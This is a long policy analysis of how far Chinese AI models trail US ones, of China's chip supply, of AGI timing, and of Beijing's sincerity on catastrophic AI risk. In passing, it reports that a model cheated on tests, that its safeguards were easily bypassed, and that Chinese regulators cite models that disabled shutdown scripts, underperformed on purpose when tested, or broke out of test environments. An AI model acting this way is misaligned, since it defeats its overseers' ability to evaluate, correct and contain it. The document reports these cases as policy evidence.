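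In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on 70 short tasks and by almost seven months on a simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.2. In Moonshot AI's own results, K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 92.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1%. It was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best US models turned an average of 20 into attacks that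 could run any code the attacker wanted, while K3 turned none. In the 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, but it finished the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and the best US models step 28 or 29. The release showed that a second Chinese company could beat Z.ai at hacking within a month, but the two institutes did not test K3 broadly enough to estimate its overall lag.

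Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that it could build complete software attacks without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model but behind the leading models.

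| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 with US models | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking only | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
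| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, building attacks | about 5 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. Its average since January 2026 is four months, but that figure compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the drop from seven months to four doesn't prove that China has caught up by three months.

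Release dates cause much of the variation. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145 on Epoch's index, roughly level with the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3 was therefore about four months behind when it appeared in July, and DeepSeek's V3.2 was about eight months behind in December. An assessment made in December might have concluded that China was falling further behind, even though the race had looked close in July.

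Progress also comes in steps, and a Chinese score usually falls between two US ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag: count from the US model just above, count from the one just below, or draw a smooth line through the scores. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored between two OpenAI record-holders, o1-mini and o1. Its lag is five months counting from o1 and more than eight counting from o1-mini. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for the July version of Qwen3 is 142 to 148, a spread equal to almost six months of progress at the recent US pace.

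That pace is 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 would take nearly seven months to close, but Epoch measured a lag of four months. Both figures can be right if US models have lately improved in large jumps. A new US release widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model that matches it.

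The published percentages for the AI gap between the US and China can't all belong to one series. Caixin Global (2026) put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had it at 9% in May and 6% in June, after 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave "around 3 percent" and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

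A percentage gap can also be close to meaningless, because many scales have no natural zero. On CAISI's scale, V4 is 37% below GPT-5.5, but adding 10,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 4% without changing the models. On a test marked out of 100, top scores bunch together, so a small gap can be misleading. GLM-5.2 made almost twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, though their scores were only 4.1 points apart (91.4% and 95.5%).

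Chinese models often cost less to use than US models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4, so an attacker using V4 could attempt about 45 times as many targets on the same budget. CAISI found a smaller difference because it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap US model of similar ability. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. The price advantage is recent, since CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that earlier DeepSeek models cost more and performed worse than US models.

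Tests that resemble real work do not settle the matter either. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects. GLM-5.2 had done far worse on PortBench two months earlier. Part of the difference may be real improvement, but scores can also overstate what a model can do. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers in Irregular's tests by cheating.

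The common estimate that China is three to six months behind mostly fits the 2026 measurements for hacking and for open-weight models in general, but six to eight months fits better for overall ability. The House Homeland Security Committee argued in November that the US can no longer safely assume a six-month lead in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, so it does not contradict a measurement of four or six months.

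Whether this spread matters depends on how long a pause US developers are considering. If one round of safety testing takes three months, a lead of four or eight months is long enough, and only DeepSeek's own figure implies otherwise. Two rounds would take six months, so the United States would still be ahead at the end if its lead is eight months, but not if it is four.

### What open weights reveal

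When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can learn its size and design, run any test on it, and find out how easily someone could misuse it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The House committee says that removing a model's safeguards altogether costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Officials defending US networks can learn most of what they need to know from published weights, without spying.

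Published weights show the minimum a company can do, and it may have stronger models it hasn't released. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders knew about the delay because Z.ai announced it, but a company that kept its best model for its own researchers or for the army would not have to tell anyone. UK AISI also says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

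US companies also hold models back. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. A comparison of public models therefore leaves out models held back in both countries, and if US laboratories hold back more than Chinese ones, the American lead is longer than the comparison shows. Intelligence from China would not correct for what US laboratories hold back.

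Distillation creates a different problem, because a test measures what a model can do but not whether its developer could have reached that level without other companies' models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

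Suppose China trails by six months and US developers stop for six months. If Chinese laboratories make their own progress, they catch up. If they depend entirely on copying, they reach the level of the last model the Americans released and then have nothing left to copy. The measured lag before the pause is the same in both cases, but in the second the United States could pause for much longer without being overtaken. Better protection against copying would also lengthen the US lead, but only in the second case.

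Analysts have looked for signs of copying in models' uneven results. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best US models on science questions but failed at the hardest attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible, since copied answers might teach a model facts better than they teach it to carry out a long attack. But training hard for popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern without any copying.

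But some evidence suggests that Z.ai's GLM models are more than copies of US models. Security researchers at Dualuse tested GLM-5.1, which people had accused of being a distillation of Claude Opus 4.6, in ten scenarios involving flaws the researchers had found themselves in real systems, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6. The sample is small, but a mere copy should not do better than its original on problems that neither had seen. GLM-5.3 is also hard to explain as a copy, because it came close to a restricted model that Z.ai could not easily have queried at scale, although Z.ai could have learned from weaker US models that were on sale.

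American companies probably hold the best records of distillation, because they can see which accounts requested millions of answers, what they asked for and when. The House committee says Chinese developers hid behind proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so tracing the requests to them would take investigation. Pooling the logs across companies still looks easier than recruiting an agent inside Z.ai.

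### How much compute China has

Published models also give away roughly how much computing went into them. A common rule of thumb is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × tokens of training text

The answer is in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic, and a token is a word or part of one. The weights reveal the number of parameters but not the amount of text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 45 trillion tokens would give three times that. Epoch AI has made such estimates for many models and grades its confidence in each:

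| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
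| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |

The best Chinese models of 2025 were far better than GPT-4, though most used less than a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for it in 2023. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Qwen3 Thinking and scored two points higher. Ranking these models by compute would have put them badly out of order, US models as well as Chinese ones. Better methods explain some of the mismatch, and distillation may explain some of the Chinese results.

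Training a model like Qwen3 takes few chips. A leading Nvidia chip of the H100 generation performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. That is about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. At that rate, Qwen3 would have needed around 1,500 such chips for three months, and a run the size of Grok 4's would have needed about 160,000. These figures are minimums, because experiments, failed runs and serving customers take many more chips.

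China gets its chips in four ways, and they differ a great deal in how well outsiders can count them.

- **Domestic production.** Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Output depends on how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer and on the supply of fast memory. Both are closely held secrets.
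- **Legal imports.** These are the easiest to count, since sellers need licences and publish their revenue, but a decision in Washington can change the total within weeks.
- **Smuggling.** Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000.
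- **Overseas rental.** A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a data centre abroad. No customs record will show them entering China, because they never do. The owner of the data centre knows who the customer is, at least on paper.

The production and smuggling figures are more than a year old, and their range is more informative than any single figure. The low and high estimates for smuggling differ by a factor of ten or more, which makes the amount of smuggling more uncertain than any serious estimate of model quality.

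The number of smuggled chips may not matter for decisions about today's models. Even 10,000 would be enough to train several models like Qwen3 at once, so a better count would not change the conclusion that China could build another. The count matters much more for an agreement. If the United States and China banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, breaking the limit in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100-class chips. The run would take nearly ten months with a hidden stock of 10,000 chips, which would give inspectors time to notice, but only about ten days with 300,000. US negotiators would need to know which stock size is closer to the truth before they could say what kind of inspection was good enough.

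The effect of export controls depends on how many chips China can make itself. If Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand weaker chips a year, foreign supply is a large part of what China has, and cutting it off would hurt. If domestic output is growing fast, the controls delay China less each year. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model China could run at once, for hacking or for research, and that number can't be inferred from the quality of the model.

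### When China might reach AGI

Most public forecasts of AGI predict when anyone will build it, not when a Chinese laboratory will. One exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China's leading company falls behind for lack of chips, then nearly catches up in early 2027, when Chinese spies steal an American model. The scenario describes one possible future and doesn't estimate a range of dates, but it shows that the Chinese date may depend little on China and mostly on how fast American laboratories advance and how well they guard their work.

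A simple forecast of when China will reach AGI adds the Chinese lag to the date on which US laboratories reach it. Suppose the US date is uncertain by two years either way, the lag is uncertain by three months either way, and the two errors are independent. The combined uncertainty is then √(24² + 3²), or about 24.2 months. Intelligence that removed all doubt about the lag would reduce that only to 24 months. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about how long AGI will take to develop, and American researchers are as well placed as anyone in Beijing to reduce it.

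The lag might also change before then. UK AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether Chinese models will match the large jump that US models made in hacking in April 2026. GLM-5.3 then appeared to match much of that jump in about five months, but this is only one case. The pace of AI progress can also change. Epoch found that models trained to reason at length have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models advanced by 6. A forecast that assumed the slower pace would have been 16 points too low after two years, which is twice the recent gap between open and closed models.

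Such a forecast would be least reliable if AI research were automated. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, US progress might speed up before Chinese progress did. At three times the present pace, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 21 points instead of 7. Chinese laboratories might reach the same stage six months later and still struggle to use it, because automated research requires enough chips to run a great many copies of a model. The number of chips in China would then matter much more than it did for training Qwen3. But if the decisive step were a method that needed little computing, counting chips would give no warning of it.

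Like the Cold War missile forecasts, these predictions depend on choices. A Chinese company has to decide to use its chips to train the largest possible model instead of serving customers, and someone has to pay for it. Whether Beijing wants AGI enough to order a company to do this is a question about its intentions.

### How long an answer stays true

The old argument for studying capabilities was that they change slowly, which is still true of chip factories. A new plant takes years to build and equip, so an accurate estimate of SMIC's output would remain useful for many months. Imports and rentals can change much faster, but the chips already in China remain there.

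The capabilities of AI models can change faster than a government's intentions. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and used the same 700-billion-parameter base. Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as its predecessor, as 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*. An estimate of Chinese hacking ability from June was therefore out of date by the end of August, while Soviet leaders' basic aims, though hard for analysts to determine, often lasted for decades.

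This affects where secret collection is worthwhile. Public testers can judge a released Chinese model within weeks, so spies would add little by reporting on its quality. They could add more on unreleased models, particularly on whether a laboratory has one much better than those it sells. The case for spying is strongest for hidden chips, because their number is a secret in Nye's sense, the published range is wide enough to change what the United States should ask for in a treaty, and the answer would still be useful after a month. The date of Chinese AGI is mostly a mystery, but a spy could steal a plan for an unusually large training run. That would give Washington months of warning, though it still would not know whether the run would work.

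According to the House committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did restrict access, testers at CAISI and UK AISI would lose their best evidence, and US agencies would have to spy to find out how good the models are.

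## What is known about Beijing's sincerity on catastrophic risk

Outsiders have to infer Beijing's sincerity from what Chinese officials say, which rules they impose, how Chinese laboratories behave, and what China does in talks with the United States. No test like CAISI's can measure what a government believes, and much of the available evidence would look the same if Beijing were pretending.

### What would count as a costly signal

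Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it falsely costs the speaker nothing extra. A Chinese diplomat can warn that AI might escape human control at the same price whether or not anyone in Beijing believes it. A costly signal is different. Let B be what a government gains if others believe that it is sincere. An act reveals sincerity if:

cost to a sincere government < B < cost to an insincere government

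The same act can cost the two governments different amounts, because one that fears a dangerous model also protects itself by holding the model back. In AI, a few acts might meet this condition:

- **Delaying a model.** The developer loses customers and gives its rivals time. A delay of months would be hard to explain as anything but caution, while a delay of days could be ordinary product testing.
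- **Funding safety work at the expense of capability.** Chips that are testing one model for dangerous behaviour cannot train the next. This costs Chinese laboratories more than American ones, because they have fewer chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, records the complaint that US chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less for testing. The complaint is plausible, though it also suits anyone who wants the restrictions lifted.
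- **Accepting inspection.** This costs most for a government that plans to cheat, since inspectors might catch it. A refusal reveals less, since even a sincere government has military secrets to protect.

Evidence should count for more when a sincere government is much more likely to produce it than an insincere one. In decision B, the chance that Beijing is sincere is 40%, and the United States should offer restraint only if that chance is above about 46%. Suppose a sincere government would issue a certain warning 95% of the time and an insincere one 85% of the time. The warning would raise the chance of sincerity only to 43%, which is too low to change the decision. If a sincere government would accept inspection half the time and an insincere one 5% of the time, acceptance would raise the chance to 87% and refusal would lower it to 26%.

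Three such warnings would raise it to 48%, enough to change the decision, but only if they were independent. Chinese officials tend to repeat wording set by top leaders, so ten warnings may provide little more evidence than one. Even an act that requires Beijing to sacrifice something may not persuade Washington, since Yarhi-Milo found that officials who saw the same act often disagreed about what it meant.

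### What Chinese officials have said

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping told its members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. He did not tell them to slow down, and most of the published account covered other matters, such as chips, basic software and the use of AI in industry. The session is still slightly better evidence of sincerity than a speech to foreign guests, because Xi was instructing his own officials.

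That September TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, helped release version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. Version 1.0 had already listed AI trying to seize control from humans as a future risk, and version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its main principles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that version 2.0 is not binding but considers it useful evidence of how Chinese policymakers think about AI risk and what standards might follow.

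TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risk. But it calls AI development the first priority, and it lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks. Its passage on monitoring, warning and response repeats Xi's formula from the study session almost word for word, which suggests that regulators take their lead from Xi and that the two texts are not independent evidence.

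The government issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Xi met Donald Trump in Washington ten days later, so the release may have been timed partly for an American audience, although TC260 had also published the two earlier versions in September.

Other statements in 2026 had different emphases. Trivium China reported that Xi raised questions about existential risk and called for new laws and risk monitoring in a July speech at the World AI Conference. In the same speech he recommitted China to open-source AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, particularly the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety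 Debate?*, observed that Chen's remedy was stronger Party leadership and tighter control of information, rather than slower development. SCSP is a US think tank that wants America to win the technological competition with China, but Chen's essay supports its description.

The most striking statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It is still stronger evidence of sincerity than most of the other statements,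 because the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell its officials what to think, and foreigners seldom read it.

### Taking leaders at their word

In *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, Bick and Potter (2026) argue that US intelligence gives too little weight to what foreign leaders say in public. In the summer of 2021, Vladimir Putin published a long essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians. It alarmed American analysts, but they concluded that he was about to invade only after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Chinese leaders spent the 2010s calling for self-reliance in chips and AI. Many analysts dismissed this because they assumed that China would not bear the cost. Beijing then accepted lower production standards and paid for sweeping industrial policies, and Chinese companies learned to make 7-nanometre chips.

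Bick and Potter limit the claim to long-term aims. Leaders often lie about timing and means, as Putin did when, days before his troops invaded Ukraine, he told the German chancellor that he would pull them back. Bick and Potter advise analysts to look for consistent patterns in how leaders describe their ultimate goals.

How far this applies to AI risk is doubtful. Putin and Xi were announcing ambitions that alarmed their rivals and raised expectations at home, so they took a risk simply by speaking. Saying that humans must control AI offends nobody, and it makes China look responsible to the foreign governments it wants to lead. Bick and Potter also chose cases in which leaders did what they had said. Estimating how often leaders mean what they say would require counting the promises they dropped as well.

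The claim that risk statements are aimed at foreigners is only partly right, since the study session, Chen's essay and the *Qiushi* article all addressed Chinese officials. Bick and Potter's own test gives a fairly clear answer. Since at least 2024, Chinese texts have repeatedly said that China must both develop AI quickly and keep it under control, and they usually put development first. If leaders mean this, their concern about risk is real but ranks below developing AI quickly. None of the statements specifies what China would give up to reduce the risk, and willingness to give something up is the part of sincerity that matters most in a negotiation.

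### What Chinese rules require

A government that feared catastrophe could order its own companies to guard against it, whatever Washington did. China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its binding rules mostly govern content.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services to exclude content the state forbids, and to pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a highly dangerous model and use it internally without breaking these rules. Separate rules on research ethics require expert review of some highly autonomous decision systems. These are more relevant to catastrophic risk, but they set no capability level at which a developer must stop.

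Recent additions follow the same pattern. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new legal requirements. The same brief reported that new guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, so it has no obvious reason to play down Chinese efforts. Beijing can write strict rules for AI companies when it wants to, as it did in a new regulation that bans virtual partners for minors, reported in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

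Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC is in no hurry to issue more binding law, and favors the interpretation that the agency uses the annual frameworks to keep its influence. Standards can later become requirements. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, whose chair, Zhou Bowen, used its first meeting in March 2026 to call for anticipating frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group's priorities for the year include agent safety and guardrails.

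Beijing's lack of binding rules is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because the US government has few of its own and the same reasoning would lead to much the same conclusion about Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes, for example, that the evaluation process Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary.

### How Chinese laboratories behave

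Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs, has the most developed published framework. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model is becoming dangerous, and "red lines" that no model should cross. But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and the companies with the strongest models have published much less. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Without them, outsiders can't judge how serious the tests are.

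Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority. Since the rules are mostly about content, much of the laboratories' safety work is too. SCSP adds that a politically sensitive answer can endanger a company's business immediately, while the risk of catastrophe is more distant.

Outside assessments of Chinese developers' safety have been harsh. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F for safety, while the best US company got a C+. Those grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which may differ from what they do in private. CAISI's tests that September did not rely on company disclosures. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for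 the US models tested. In 2026 Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 most of the time.

Chinese AI companies show signs of more effort on safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop agents from gaming their rewards, and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking. Across models in general, however, Concordia found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August its risk indices had risen severalfold. Its monitor also covers American models, so these trends are not peculiar to China.

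Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a costly signal from a leading Chinese company. The signal is small because two weeks is short compared with a capability gap of several months, and a company can sell access to a model while withholding its weights. Trivium China also describes Beijing as willing to slow model releases, but attributes this to a preference for stability over quick gains and does not mention catastrophe.

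The habit of publishing weights at all is harder to reconcile with fear of catastrophic misuse. Once a company has released a model, nobody can recall it, and its safeguards are easy to remove. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted Chinese developers' reply that open weights let security teams inspect and adapt a model for defence. That argument is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws, but much less so for one that could help someone make a pathogen. Trivium attributes Xi's support to commercial and diplomatic motives, because cheap open models bring other countries onto Chinese technology. Giving up that advantage for safety's sake would be credible evidence that Beijing takes the risk seriously. China introduced AI export controls in the autumn, but Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

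### What talks with the United States have produced

In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos put AI safety back on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. China's commerce ministry confirmed only that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, as part of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

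Xi then visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November Bessent said that a new round of dialogue had begun and that the two governments were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

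Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese account gave little more detail. Xi had called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

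None of this has required Beijing to give anything up yet, so it is little evidence for or against Beijing's sincerity. Washington hasn't tested Beijing by asking for much. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that this was China's position too.

| Costly act | Nearest Chinese example | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | The delay was short, and companies can sell access meanwhile |
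| Putting safety before capability | ByteDance's new safety department; DeepSeek's private tests | Outsiders don't know what either gave up |
| Accepting inspection | None | The 2026 talks were about dialogue and alerts |

The incident channel could produce better evidence of Beijing's sincerity than speeches do. If a Chinese model broke out of its test environment and attacked foreign computers, a prompt and truthful warning to Washington would embarrass Beijing and reveal something about the model. Giving that warning anyway would distinguish China from the Soviet Union, which lied about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

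### Three readings of the record

**Beijing is sincerely worried.** Chinese warnings have become more concrete over several years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) already saw this change in early 2025, when China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Framework 3.0 describes in detail how models might deceive their testers, and a government that only wanted to appear concerned would hardly need such detail. The Communist Party also has a strong motive to worry, because few governments are so determined to control everything within their borders, and an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control as well.

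A report from a major state-affiliated think tank may be the best evidence for this reading. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. A government trying to impress foreigners would have little reason to publish that, so the ranking looks like the honest opinion of people who thought the danger was real but not urgent.

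**On one reading, Beijing worries mainly about domestic stability.** The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise to make AI *anquan* could be about preventing a runaway model or censoring a rumour about a Politburo member. SCSP argues that China's debate is about control and speed, whereas America's is about safety and speed, and it asks whose control Xi means by "human control". Chen's essay and nearly all the binding rules support this reading. Asia Society likewise found that regulators remain focused on content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The *Qiushi* article fits this reading less well, because it discusses AI as a threat to human survival, which is not a censorship problem.

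**One reading is that Beijing talks about catastrophic risk to slow the United States.** A country that trails in a race gains if the leader slows down to be careful, and talking about shared danger is an easy way to encourage that. Beijing also uses the language of safety to argue against export controls, as Framework 3.0 shows. But its response to a proposal in September is fairly good evidence against this reading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier development worldwide in cooperation with China, which a government that wanted American laboratories to slow down had good reason to welcome. Instead, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Beijing may have wanted only the Americans to slow down and feared that the plan would bind China as well, but it could still have praised the warnings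 without accepting the plan.

The ministry's reaction does not rule out sincere concern, because a pause at that moment would have left American companies ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a competitor that is behind may refuse to pause even if it fears catastrophe. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China was not receptive to a pause on American companies' terms because it sees AI as a matter of sovereignty.

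A combination of the first two readings fits the evidence best. Beijing's fear of political disorder is strong enough to produce binding rules. Its fear of losing control of AI seems real but more recent, and has so far seemed too weak to make anyone give up much.

### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members said that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race and might help to start one. By contrast, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argue that Americans overlook China's pursuit of AGI because some of it uses approaches other than large language models, including brain-inspired research.

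In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Brookings scholar Kyle Chan sees Chinese policy as aimed mainly at putting AI to use throughout the economy. Official targets support this view. China's "AI+" initiative aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. Beijing has also taken a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips, which a government racing to AGI would presumably want as soon as possible. Trivium China takes this hard line as a sign that Beijing is planning for a decade rather than a year.

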